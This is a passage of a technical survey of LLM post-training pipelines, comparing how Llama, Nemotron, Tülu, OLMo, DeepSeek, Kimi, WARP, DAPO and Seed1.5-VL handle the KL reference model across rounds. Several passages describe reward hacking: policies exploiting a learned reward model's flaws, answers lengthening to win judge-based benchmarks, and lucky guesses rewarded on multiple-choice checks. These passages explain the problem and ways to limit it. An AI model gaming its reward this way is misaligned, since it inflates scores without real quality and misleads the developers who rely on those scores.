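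This is useful evidence from a full-scale project with human judges, but it is limited. The researchers don't give the size of the improvement, the number of DPO steps, or whether the reference started again from a new SFT model each round. They also don't mention trying a frozen reference with a smaller β, which would also have let the policy move further. The result may not apply to text, because a frozen language model limits how much damage a weak anchor can do. Nothing in the text chapter suggests that Meta used a moving average there.

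After DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the image models on a small set of carefully rewritten and checked examples, a stage called quality tuning. They describe no reference model for this stage. To make sure the models kept their skills, they stopped training early and chose checkpoints by benchmark scores.

### Llama 4

Meta changed the order of its post-training for Llama 4, released in April 2025. Lockwood's *llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which describes "lightweight" SFT followed by online reinforcement learning and then "lightweight" DPO. Meta post-trained Llama 3's text models using only SFT and DPO, without online reinforcement learning.

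Meta's explanation is that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics (quoted at more length in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Meta used Llama models to judge how difficult its examples were, removed more than half of the data as too easy, and ran SFT on the rest. It also chose harder prompts for reinforcement learning.

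This fits the theory of coverage, since heavy SFT on easy examples could make a policy's answers more uniform, leaving fewer good ones to discover. But Meta reduced SFT and made the examples harder at the same time, so its account doesn't show which change mattered more.

The quoted outline of the three stages doesn't identify a reference for either reinforcement learning or DPO. If Meta kept the pattern that Llama 3's text models seem to follow, the reference for the final DPO stage would be the policy produced by reinforcement learning, and DPO would limit only the last and smallest part of the model's total change.

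## Open recipes from RLHF Workflow to Tülu 3 and its successors

RLHF Workflow (Dong et al.) states its reference model explicitly, whereas readers of Meta's reports have to infer the reference from scattered remarks. The recipe trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds of DPO. Each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses the first SFT model as its reference.

### Inherited weights and a fixed reference

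RLHF Workflow trains its own SFT model by fine-tuning pretrained Llama 3 on open instruction data. In each round, it samples several responses from the current policy to each of 20,000 new prompts, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. A reward model scores the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a preference pair unless they are identical. It then runs DPO on these pairs for two epochs with β = 0.1.

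In the instructions for the project's repository, *online rlhf*, the DPO command takes the starting model and the reference model as separate arguments. The worked example sets both to the same model, but it covers only the first round. The paper describes the later rounds in its pseudocode and in its account of the training.

Xiong and colleagues (2023) and Anthropic had both trained a fresh policy in every round. To save time, Dong and colleagues instead started each round from the previous policy's weights. They report that this halved their training time with no loss of performance, but they give no scores for the comparison.

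The halving also suggests that rounds two and three used only new pairs, although the pseudocode trains each round on all the pairs collected so far. With three equal batches, the pseudocode would use 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total. Training only on the newest batch would use 60,000 in total, exactly half. The researchers also say that their policy saw the same data as a restarted one would, in a different order, which supports the same reading.

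If so, the policy retained most of what it learned in earlier rounds through its starting weights. With a fixed reference, it can lose learned behavior that the latest data doesn't cover (see the section on theory). The risk is smaller here than with human labels because the same reward model scored every batch, so the newest pairs still reflected the same criteria.

### A judge that never changed

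The reward model appears to have stayed frozen. The pseudocode takes it as an input before the first round and has no step that updates it. RLHFlow's Hugging Face collection, *Online RLHF*, includes this reward model and prompt sets numbered by round.

Dong and colleagues trained the reward model on about 849,000 comparisons from ten public datasets. People made roughly a third of the judgements, and GPT-4 made most of the others. The reward model started from Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model because the project's SFT model didn't exist yet. None of the reward model's training data came from the policies whose responses it would later score.

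Each round fits DPO's implicit reward to new pairs labeled by the frozen reward model. Fresh samples can help the policy learn that model's preferences more accurately, but they can't reveal the reward model's mistakes. In Anthropic's loop, crowdworkers could correct such mistakes.

With a fixed reference and a frozen judge, every round has the same ideal policy. Extra rounds can still help because DPO learns from a limited number of pairs. Sampling new pairs from the current policy lets it train on the judge's rankings of responses it is now likely to write.

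Even the ideal case differs slightly from what the researchers ran. Their theory assumes each label is drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so a response that scores 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time. In practice, they always labeled the higher-scoring response the winner, so DPO gets the same label whether the gap is 0.1 or 5.

### Better chat scores and longer answers

Three rounds improved the model's scores on benchmarks that use GPT-4 as a judge. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model beats a version of GPT-4, here corrected for length. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from real users.

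| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Average length on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 | Not given |
| DPO on a ready-made dataset | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 | Not given |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 38.1 | Not given | 22.1 | 382 |
| Three rounds with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | Not given | 24.3 | 745 |

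The gap between the second and third rows is weaker evidence for repeated rounds than it looks, because the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels changed along with the number of rounds. The model trained on ready-made comparisons, which came from a dataset called Nectar, also trained for one epoch instead of two. Dong and colleagues plot performance against the number of rounds, but they report scores and lengths only for finished models.

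The answers became much longer than the SFT model's, even though the reward model's scores seemed only weakly related to length. On the SFT model's responses, the average correlation between score and length was only 0.06, compared with 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. Choosing the best and worst of several responses magnifies a small correlation. If scores and lengths followed a normal distribution, the best of eight responses would be longer than the worst in about 55% of pairs at a correlation of 0.06, and in about 65% at 0.19. DPO then learns from 20,000 such pairs per round. The correlation may also have been higher for later policies, whose responses were not tested this way.

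To shorten the answers, the researchers subtracted 0.001 points per character from the reward before choosing pairs, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than another had to score one point higher to rank equally. The resulting model wrote answers 42% shorter. It did better on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length. The model trained with UltraRM-13B also beat it on Arena-Hard but lost badly on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the three-round model's gain on Arena-Hard therefore probably comes from its longer answers.

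The model's other skills improved or declined only slightly. Between the SFT model and the three-round model, scores rose from 74.2% to 80.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 53.4% to 60.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Scores fell by 0.6 points on one coding test and 1.5 on another. RLHFlow's *LLaMA3 iterative DPO final*, the page for the released model, lists the same results.

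Dong and colleagues chose that model partly to avoid overoptimisation. They could reach 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7% on Arena-Hard, but scores on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They picked a model with more modest scores after people looked at its answers to randomly chosen prompts. A fixed reference with β = 0.1 evidently wasn't enough to prevent this drop. The researchers don't report the KL between the final policy and the SFT model, but they released both, so anyone with enough computing power could measure it.

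### Nemotron-4 340B: resetting the reference three times

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the opposite choice of reference. After SFT and one stage of DPO, NVIDIA ran three rounds of reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). Each round used the preceding stage's checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference, beginning with the DPO checkpoint.

The researchers designed RPO because DPO ignores how much better one response is than another. They noticed that DPO pushed down good responses merely because they had narrowly lost, and that the probability of the chosen responses fell too. Longer training tended to improve one benchmark at the expense of another. Like Meta with Llama 3, they added a likelihood term to the DPO loss, but they also replaced the all-or-nothing label. RPO compares two gaps:

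a = β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

b = η · ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here a is the gap in DPO's implicit reward, b is the reward model's gap, and η is a scaling factor that NVIDIA set to 1. The loss is the KL divergence between the two win probabilities that these gaps imply:

RPO loss = σ(b) log[ σ(b) / σ(a) ] + (1 − σ(b)) log[ (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) ]

The loss reaches zero when a equals b, so training can stop there. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, DPO initially pushes a upwards with a strength of 0.50, which falls to 0.27 when a reaches 1. RPO's push starts at 0.23 and falls to zero at the same point. If the chosen response scores only 0.1 points higher, RPO's initial push is about a twentieth of DPO's.

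Resetting the reference partly undoes this protection. The new reference equals the policy, so a returns to zero and RPO trains the policy toward the same gap again. If the reward model and β stay the same and every round reaches its optimum, three rounds produce a policy proportional to π_DPO · exp(3r/β), where π_DPO is the DPO checkpoint. One round with η = 3 would have the same target. The number of rounds therefore determines how far the policy moves from π_DPO, even though the stopping point limits overfitting within each round.

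How much this matters depends on β, which NVIDIA tuned between 0.001 and 1 without reporting the value it chose. At β = 1, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 in one round and by 20 in three. At β = 0.1, a single round would multiply them by 22,000. A short run with a small learning rate would probably stop well before that, so the amount of training would matter more than where the loss reaches its minimum.

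### What each RPO round added

NVIDIA evaluated the model after every stage, so readers can see the effect of each reset. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
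| HumanEval (coding) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

MMLU and GSM8K scores kept improving with more rounds, which matches the researchers' description of the model, but HumanEval scores fell in round two and MT-Bench scores fell in round three. The HumanEval drop amounts to four of its 164 problems and may be noise. Round one produced more than half of the total gain over the DPO checkpoint on four of the five tests, including about nine-tenths of the gain on IFEval.

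That first jump isn't a clean test of RPO either. When the researchers moved from DPO to RPO, they also enlarged the preference data from 160,000 to 300,000 examples, relaxed the quality filter and weakened the likelihood term. The data also resembled some of the tests, since it included prompts from GSM8K's training set and NVIDIA built its instruction-following prompts from the templates behind IFEval. The scores in that table show that three resets did no obvious harm to these skills, but NVIDIA reports no run with a fixed reference, so we can't tell whether one would have done as well.

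Human raters judged only the final model. On 136 prompts, it beat a GPT-4 version from late 2023 in 28% of comparisons, tied in 47% and lost in 25%. The raters found 20% of its answers too long, compared with 26% of GPT-4's. That 20% is lower than one might fear after three resets against a single reward model, but the length of the answers after each round would be more informative.

### NVIDIA's two loops

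The RPO rounds were part of a larger loop that changed the pretrained model and the training data. NVIDIA aligned its models while pretraining was still under way. It first used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, to generate conversations and preference data, and aligned an early Nemotron checkpoint on them. The aligned model surpassed Mixtral and then generated better data for aligning a later, stronger pretrained checkpoint.

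As with Llama 3, the generated data carried behaviour from one pass to the next, while the weights came from a newer pretrained model. The three RPO rounds in the final pass instead carried the weights over from one round to the next. Describing Nemotron's alignment as "iterative" could refer to either loop, and the two have very different consequences for drift.

The reward model was trained on about 10,000 human-annotated comparisons. It scores five attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them into a weighted sum. The researchers found that this helped it distinguish helpful answers from merely long ones. They had used a language model as the judge for early versions of the preference data, but switched to the reward model when it proved much more accurate on a set of hard comparisons (87% against 54%).

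NVIDIA doesn't mention retraining the reward model between RPO rounds, so it was probably frozen. The same model also filtered the SFT conversations and helped select the chosen responses for DPO, so an error in it could affect several stages. For mathematics and some instruction-following prompts, programs checked the answers to determine which response was preferred. The report doesn't explain how RPO handled cases where the program and the reward model disagreed. If the loss were applied as written, it would train the policy towards the response that the program had rejected.

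NVIDIA released the pretrained model, the final model and the reward model, so outsiders can test the reward model on the final policy's answers. Measuring the drift in each round would also require the DPO and intermediate RPO checkpoints, which are not among the released models.

### Tülu 3: three stages in a row

*Tulu 3* (2024) notes that earlier open recipes such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr did well on chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) set out to close this gap and to publish what failed as well as what worked.

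Tülu 3 applies three different methods in sequence to Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1, rather than repeating one human-feedback loop. The methods are SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. The reference model also changes, from the SFT model during DPO to the DPO model during RLVR, so no stage penalises the total distance from the SFT model.

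For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected responses from many models, including its own SFT model, and had GPT-4o rate them. Adding the SFT model's responses gave better average results than using other models' responses alone. The SFT model's responses are on-policy only at the start of DPO and become slightly out of date as training changes the policy. Unlike Dong and colleagues, Ai2 did not collect a second batch.

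Ai2 also changed the loss to deal with length. It divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens, |y|:

Loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − (β/|y⁻|) log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

If training makes every token 1% more likely than under the reference, the plain log-ratio is about 3 for a 300-token response and 6 for a 600-token one, so ordinary DPO credits the longer response with twice the change. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length gives both the same credit. This removes one way the loss can favour length, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers in GPT-4o's ratings.

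In the RLVR stage, the policy receives a fixed reward if its answer passes a check and nothing if it fails. The checks cover mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. Ai2 also trained an ordinary reward model but used it only to initialise PPO's value model, which predicts how much reward a partly written response will earn. Adding the reward model's score to the verifiable reward made results worse. The final recipe therefore omits that score, so the policy cannot exploit it, and a poor value model mainly makes learning slower or noisier.

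When Ai2 weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from the DPO model and scored lower on average across benchmarks. Runs that started from the SFT model could reach the same verifiable reward as runs from the DPO model, but they moved further from their starting point.

A KL penalty can help even when the reward is reliable, as a small calculation suggests. Suppose the reference solves a problem half the time. The closest policy that always solves it drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.69 nats, or 3 nats if the reference solves the problem 5% of the time. Moving further from the reference adds no accuracy on that problem and may harm other skills. Ai2 used a reward of 10 and β = 0.05 for its 8B model, so the penalty for moving 3 nats is only 0.15 points. This is small enough to let the policy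 learn the right answer, but it still discourages needless changes.

### OLMo 2 and OLMo 3: repeating RLVR and dropping the penalty

Ai2 next applied the recipe to OLMo 2, its own family of pretrained models, first released in late 2024. The 13B model went through RLVR three times. After the first pass, on the full mixture of tasks, the model scored lower on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, than an earlier development version had. The team then ran a second pass on GSM8K's training problems and a third on MATH's.

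These passes resemble the rounds of a moving-reference pipeline, assuming that each pass used its starting checkpoint as the reference, as is usual in RLVR. The checks stay correct from pass to pass, so repetition doesn't compound the errors of a learned reward model. But the third pass could weaken something learned in the first, because it trained only on mathematics and its penalty didn't measure distance from the DPO model. The two extra passes also changed the training problems and added training, so their results don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

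OLMo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, drops the KL penalty. Its reasoning models go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and without the penalty the last stage has no reference policy. Ai2 says this lets the policy change more freely, and reports that it did not lead to overoptimisation or unstable training. Clipping still limits individual updates, and reinforcement learning still starts from the DPO checkpoint.

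This doesn't contradict the Tülu 3 ablation, because OLMo 3 uses a different algorithm, longer reasoning and a wider range of tasks, and Ai2 changed several parts of the method together. The result is also less reassuring for open-ended chat than for mathematics, because a language model scores the chat responses and the policy can again exploit its scoring errors. In December 2025, Ai2 released a version of the 32B reasoning model trained with the same reinforcement learning for about three more weeks. Ai2 reported further gains in mathematics and instruction following, which suggests that the missing penalty hadn't caused an early collapse on the skills it tested.

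OLMo 3 also moved away from on-policy preference data. For the reasoning models' DPO stage, Ai2 paired responses from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B and treated the larger model's response as the better one. The model being trained learns from the difference in quality between the two. On-policy samples helped in Tülu 3's setting, but evidently a good DPO stage doesn't always need them.

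### The recipes compared

In the table, "stated" means the developers say so in their documentation, "code" means the published commands show it, and "inferred" means it follows from the rest of the recipe.

| Recipe | Starting checkpoint | Reference | Reward signal | Refreshed or frozen | Reported drift or regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Workflow, three DPO rounds | Previous round's policy (stated) | First SFT model (stated; a separate setting in the code) | Reward model picks the best and worst responses (stated; code) | Frozen (inferred) | Much longer answers; small losses in coding (stated) |
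| Nemotron-4 340B, three RPO rounds | Previous round's policy (stated) | Same checkpoint as the start (stated) | Reward model's score gaps (stated) | Frozen (inferred) | MT-Bench and HumanEval each fell in one round (stated) |
| Tülu 3, DPO then RLVR | SFT model, then DPO model (stated) | Same checkpoint as the start of each stage (inferred) | GPT-4o's ratings, then programs (stated) | One batch of ratings; fixed checks (inferred) | Weaker penalties gave more KL and lower average scores (stated) |
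| OLMo 2 13B, three RLVR passes | DPO model, then the previous pass's policy (stated) | Same checkpoint as the start of each pass (inferred) | Programs (stated) | Fixed checks; the problems changed (stated) | Mathematics scores below an earlier version after pass one (stated) |
| OLMo 3 reasoning models, reinforcement learning | DPO model (stated) | None (stated) | Programs, and a language model for chat (stated) | Frozen (inferred) | No overoptimisation seen without the penalty (stated) |

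## Recent pipelines that reset, average or drop the reference

Several developers deliberately changed the reference before Ai2 dropped it from OLMo 3. Most were training models to reason, in runs long enough that a good policy might end up far from its starting point. Some periodically replaced the reference with the current policy, while others averaged it or removed it. Others went back to SFT and trained a new model on the previous model's best answers.

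The risk of loosening the constraint to the reference depends on the reward. A learned reward model loses accuracy as the policy moves away from the reference, but a program that compares a final answer with the known solution is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar responses. Staying near the reference is less necessary with such a program, though it can still protect qualities that the program doesn't check.

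### Iterative GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), together with an iterative version that resets the reference every round. GRPO does without PPO's value model. It draws a group of responses to each question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 responses are correct and a correct response gets a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong gives no training signal.

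Each round of iterative GRPO starts by copying the current policy into the reference. The policy then trains for a set number of steps, and DeepSeek updates the reward model on the policy's latest samples to reduce the risk of a mismatch between reward model and policy. The update continues from the reward model's existing weights and mixes in 10% of historical data.

Anthropic retrained its reward models from scratch on all the comparisons collected so far. DeepSeek's loop replays only a little old data, which is less risky there because its reference model changes between rounds.

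DeepSeek ran two iterations on a 7-billion-parameter model and reports a significant improvement, mostly in the first iteration. The reference and the reward model changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The reward model was also unusual because it learned from labels that a rule assigned by checking the final answers. DeepSeek could have used this rule directly as the reward, as it later did.

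Two other experiments in *DeepSeekMath* are relevant to what repeated rounds can achieve. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked about equally well early in training whether the samples came from the SFT model or the current policy, but later the current policy's samples were clearly better. *DeepSeekMath* also found that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer among several samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good answers more frequent without increasing the range of problems the model could solve.

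### DeepSeek-R1's reference every 400 steps

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any SFT, uses the same algorithm on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives its settings, which differ from the earlier model's in almost every respect:

| | DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward model trained on correctness labels | Rules for accuracy and format |
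| KL coefficient | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, then 65,536 |

The training loop for R1-Zero works as follows:

1. Use the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as both the first policy and the first reference.
2. Draw 16 responses to each question from the current policy, 8,192 responses in all.
3. Score each response for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, with equal weight.
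4. Turn the scores into advantages within each group of 16.
5. Split the responses into 16 batches of 512 and take one training step on each, with a KL coefficient of 0.001.
6. Return to step 2 for new responses. After every 400 training steps, replace the reference with the latest policy.

Each reference therefore lasted for 25 sets of responses, and the full 10,400-step run used 26 references. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

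DeepSeek's researchers explain that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps. They updated the reference to balance exploration and training stability. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't describe a particular failure that led to this choice or compare the run with one that kept its first reference.

They do explain why the penalty's form matters for long answers. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer response accumulates a larger penalty. At 0.01 nats per token and a coefficient of 0.001, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.01 points and one of 30,000 tokens loses 0.3. This could discourage the long reasoning that DeepSeek wanted. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the loss instead, using this estimate for each sample:

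KL estimate = u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π

The estimate is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. In the gradient given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now also covers later work, the penalty adds β(u − 1) to the advantage, so its effect on training is lopsided. If the policy has made a token far more likely than the reference did, u is close to zero and the penalty subtracts at most β, which for R1-Zero is only 0.001, compared with an advantage of 1.73. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times less likely and then samples it, the penalty adds about 1.

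R1-Zero's penalty therefore did little to stop the policy from favouring new behaviour, but it could have a strong effect when an almost abandoned behaviour reappeared. Averaged over many samples, the penalty's gradient equals that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, so the formula for how rewards accumulate across resets describes such runs only loosely.

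R1-Zero also drifted in ways its reward didn't measure, giving answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the released model, the researchers first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with the same 400-step interval and KL coefficient. They also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance but produced answers that people found easier to read. The new reward addressed language mixing directly, whereas a stronger KL penalty towards the pretrained model might not have reduced it, because that model had also learned from text in both languages.

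Clipping did little to restrain the policy in this stage either. DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10, where 0.2 is typical. Clipping therefore removed a good response's gradient only after the response had become 11 times as likely as when the policy generated it. The researchers warn that a high value may make training unstable, but say a low one cuts off the gradient for many tokens.

### Less time with a learned reward

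DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. A program can't check answers to general questions, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for them. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had judged, and the other for safety on labelled responses to 106,000 prompts.

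These models were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws. The paper also says the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If the reference was still replaced every 400 steps, only one replacement, at step 1,600, happened while the preference reward was active, so the policy had little time to build one exploit on top of another.

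Resets can nevertheless work well with learned rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a fixed reference whose penalty coefficient is divided by i in round i, so that both methods would have the same optimum if every round converged (see the section on theory). This schedule did noticeably better than a constant coefficient but didn't match resets.

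They attribute the difference to the path the policy takes. After a reset, the penalty holds the policy near a region where the reward model proved good in the previous round. A weaker penalty towards the first model does not keep it there. Training for more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between KL and the score from a "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality. Developers who use a learned reward may therefore do better to let each round settle before resetting, though this takes more computation.

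### Resets after a stall

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 method for training small reasoning models for much longer than usual. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ordinary training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective. To avoid this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's state, which includes running averages of past gradients.

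*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a later NVIDIA report on prolonged training, reports that scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces suddenly dropped when the researchers extended their first run without changing its settings. In other cases, improvement levelled off while the KL divergence jumped. The researchers reset the reference and the optimizer together, and say this restored stability and allowed further progress.

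The lopsided GRPO penalty could help explain the jumps. As a policy moves away from an old reference, more tokens become rare under the policy but common under the reference, and sampling one of them produces a sudden large gradient. Resetting the reference makes every u equal to 1, which removes those gradients. This is only a conjecture. Clearing the optimizer's state could have helped just as much, since old gradient averages can also destabilise training.

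If developers reset the reference only after validation scores drop, the policy may already have lost a skill, and copying that policy into the reference would anchor later training to the damaged model. They therefore need to copy a checkpoint from before the drop, or accept that later training has to recover the skill from the reward alone. DeepSeek's fixed schedule doesn't wait for a drop, but it can also copy a bad checkpoint unless someone tests each one first.

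### Kimi's per-iteration reference

Moonshot AI builds reference resets into the loss for Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025. At every iteration, the current model becomes the reference for the next update. Moonshot also resets the optimizer each time, reasoning that a new reference creates a new optimization problem.

Huang and colleagues class the Kimi method among algorithms that fit the policy's log-ratios to rewards by least squares. The starting point is the optimum for one round from the theory section. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The training loss is the squared gap between the two sides, with the average reward r̄ of the sampled responses in place of the last term:

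Loss = ( r − r̄ − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] )²

A response that scores above the average should become more likely than it is under the reference, by an amount that shrinks as β grows.

Replacing β log Z with the average reward is an approximation that works best when each update is small, so it suits methods that take short steps and reset the reference often. Suppose a quarter of the responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.25. At β = 5, which keeps updates small, the exact term is 0.27, but at β = 0.5 it is 0.48. With the smaller β, using the average would set the target probability of every response, correct or wrong, too high, and no policy could meet all these targets because probabilities must sum to one.

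Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for resets that also cover simplified versions of this loss. As with DeepSeek's resets, nothing pulls the model back toward the run's initial model.

### WARP and weight averaging

Google DeepMind's WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, moves the reference gradually. Its researchers published it in 2024 for training with learned reward models, where they wanted high rewards without losing knowledge from pretraining or exploiting the reward model. WARP averages weights at three points in each iteration:

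1. Several reinforcement-learning runs start from the same model. Each penalises KL from an exponential moving average of its own policy, so the reference trails the policy.
2. The developers merge the resulting policies by spherical interpolation, which combines the directions in which the runs moved and keeps the size of the movement.
3. They interpolate between the merged policy and the model that the iteration started from. The result is the starting point for the next iteration.

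WARP's second step uses spherical interpolation because plain averaging, which Meta used for Llama 3, tends to shrink the movement away from the start. When two runs move equally far in perpendicular directions, spherical interpolation produces a model that is just as far from the start as they are. This preserves the movement from reinforcement learning until the third step, which determines how much of it to undo.

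The third step can be written as:

θ_next = (1 − η) · θ_start + η · θ_merged

Here θ stands for the weights, and η is the share of each iteration's movement that is kept. If η is 0.3 and three iterations each move the weights by one unit in the same direction, the model ends up 0.9 units from the original SFT model instead of 3. Each iteration is pulled back only towards its own starting point, so the distance from the SFT model can keep growing. At the end, WARP also interpolates between the last merged policy and the original SFT model, which gives developers a range of models to choose from without further training. Models closer to the merged policy score higher but have drifted further from the SFT model.

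A trailing reference lets each run move further than a fixed one would. Interpolating back toward an earlier policy then undoes part of that movement, including changes the reward model wrongly encouraged. It also undoes part of what the policy rightly learned, because it reduces all changes alike.

Google's Gemma reports confirm that WARP influenced released models, but not exactly how. The Gemma 2 report (2024) cites WARP for averaging models from runs with different settings, which corresponds to WARP's second step. The Gemma 3 report (2025) lists an improved version of WARP among the methods behind its reinforcement-learning stage. Neither statement establishes that Gemma's KL reference was a moving average.

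### Removing the KL term

DAPO, a GRPO variant that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, removes the KL penalty. DAPO argues that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, but that training for long reasoning moves the model far away anyway. It describes the restriction as unnecessary when a program can verify the rewards.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, from StepFun and Tsinghua in the same month, trains a pretrained model using PPO without a KL term. It drops the reference to avoid tuning the penalty, keeping a second large model in memory and computing that model's probabilities for every response. The paper reports that training remained stable.

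Other parts of the method then have to keep training steady, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists clipping and dynamic sampling among them. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so every batch contains a useful signal. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit to keep the policy's responses varied. Under the usual limit of 0.2, training can raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, so unusual continuations become more likely only slowly. None of these measures limits how far the policy can move in total from the initial model.

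ByteDance set the KL coefficient separately for each kind of reward when training Seed1.5-VL, a model for images, video and text (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The coefficient is 0 for prompts with verifiable answers, to leave the policy free to explore, and 0.00001 for general prompts, which a learned reward model scores, to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Both kinds of prompt appear in the same batches.

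Even the nonzero coefficient is very small. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so if the penalty is summed over tokens, a 10,000-token response that averages 0.1 nats per token loses only 0.01. The design of the reward probably did more than the penalty to limit exploitation. During training, the reward model compares the policy's answer with a known correct answer or the best of several SFT responses, and the reward is based on the probability it assigns to the policy's answer being better. Once the policy's answer nearly always wins, exaggerating features that the reward model scores highly can add little reward.

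ByteDance also kept updating the reward model's data and the annotators' guidelines. Annotators ranked responses from the company's best current models, starting from a suggested ranking generated by the latest reward model to save time. That could make them less likely to notice the reward model's mistakes, which are the most important ones for the new data to correct.

Verifiable rewards can be exploited too. A model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and reinforcement learning would reward the reasoning that led to the lucky guess. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes removing the options from such questions, so that the model had to produce the answer itself, and discarding questions that could be solved without the image. DeepSeek-R1's training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so luck played some part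 in its rewards.

### Restarting from filtered answers

Seed1.5-VL also went through four training rounds, with outputs from one reinforcement-learning run used as training data before the next. ByteDance first prompted the pretrained model with a few annotated solutions to get a small set of poor long-reasoning examples, which it used to train the first SFT model. After each reinforcement-learning run, ByteDance gave the resulting model new, difficult prompts and kept the answers that verifiers marked correct. It added these answers to the next SFT model's data, then ran reinforcement learning again.

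The Seed1.5-VL pipeline restarted because a stronger SFT model led to a stronger final model, even after further reinforcement learning. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes consistent improvements over the four rounds and doesn't identify a stall that forced a restart. The plan was to continue until the prompts ran out and performance stopped improving.

As with Llama 3, restarting from data let ByteDance remove unwanted habits by filtering out endless repetition, needlessly long reasoning and other flaws in the text, even when the final answer was correct. Such filters catch only the flaws that developers anticipate.

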